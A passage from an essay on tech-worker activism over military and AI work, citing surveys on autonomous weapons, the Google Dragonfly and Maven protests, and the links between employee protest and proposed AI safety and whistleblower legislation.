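Opinions on military work depend on what the work is for. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine learning researchers in 2019 and found overwhelming opposition to researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but much less to other military uses, especially logistics. The public seems to agree about the weapons. In an Ipsos poll of 28 countries, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots published in 2021, 61% of respondents opposed them.

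So the Google employees who asked their company in 2026 to refuse all classified work probably wanted more than most of their peers did. Those who asked for firm limits on autonomous weapons had much wider support. But these surveys are several years old and don't cover the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which may have changed people's minds in either direction.

Lab employees who worry about AI safety may have views closer to the public's than to other experts'. In Pew Research Center surveys published in 2025, 51% of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 15% of AI experts. But the two groups largely agreed about regulation, with 58% of the public and 56% of the experts worrying more that the government would do too little than too much. Hashim and colleagues report a more recent poll in which voters wanted the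 next president to support an AI slowdown.

Public agreement weakens the complaint that employees are forcing a minority's values on everyone else, at least when they ask for caution or for limits on autonomous weapons, but it doesn't give them any authority.

### Does protest replace formal checks or help create them?

Some of the Dragonfly protesters did not want to be a permanent check. According to BuzzFeed News, two employees who circulated the August 2018 letter wrote that organising against each new project "cannot be our only safeguard against unethical decisions". They called it "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole" and said it "assumes employees know about a project to begin with".

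Their letter instead asked Google to create lasting structures: an ethics review that included ordinary employees, and ombudspeople appointed with input from staff. It also asked the company to assess Dragonfly and Maven against its own AI principles. Eight years later, DeepMind's union organisers are still asking for an independent ethics body.

Protest can hinder formal checks if a company responds with a voluntary promise and the pressure for a law then fades. Boag and colleagues warned in 2022 that, without legislation, suppliers of facial recognition could start selling it again once they no longer feared a backlash. Microsoft tied its promise to a national law that Congress has never passed.

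There is better evidence that protest helps to create formal checks, usually by giving officials information or a proposal. The National Whistleblower Center's *Call for the Passage of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* cites the Right to Warn letter in its case for that bill. Hashim and colleagues describe the SAFE AI Act as the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI development. It would let a federal agency limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. The bill came four months after more than 1,000 lab employees asked the government to help make such pacing possible. The break-in at Hugging Face gave legislators a separate reason to act, so the employees' statement may have mattered less than the timing suggests.

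The six companies signed their accord with the White House on 29 September, before Anthropic and OpenAI announced their new arrangements with outside evaluators. Both companies may have been preparing for the auditors that the government wanted, which is another reason to be careful about crediting that autumn's resignations with the new arrangements.

Activists seem to do best when they work with others. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises a study of how AI companies are governed, which found that the best results often come when several kinds of people work together. In the Maven case, for example, workers leaked information to the press and signed their open letter after the press had reported it.

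So far, this cooperation has produced more law on model safety than on military or immigration contracts. The three bills in Congress mainly concern models too dangerous to release, not what a government may do with the models it buys. Even if all three passed, Google's staff would have no more legal help against a contract like the one their company signed in April.
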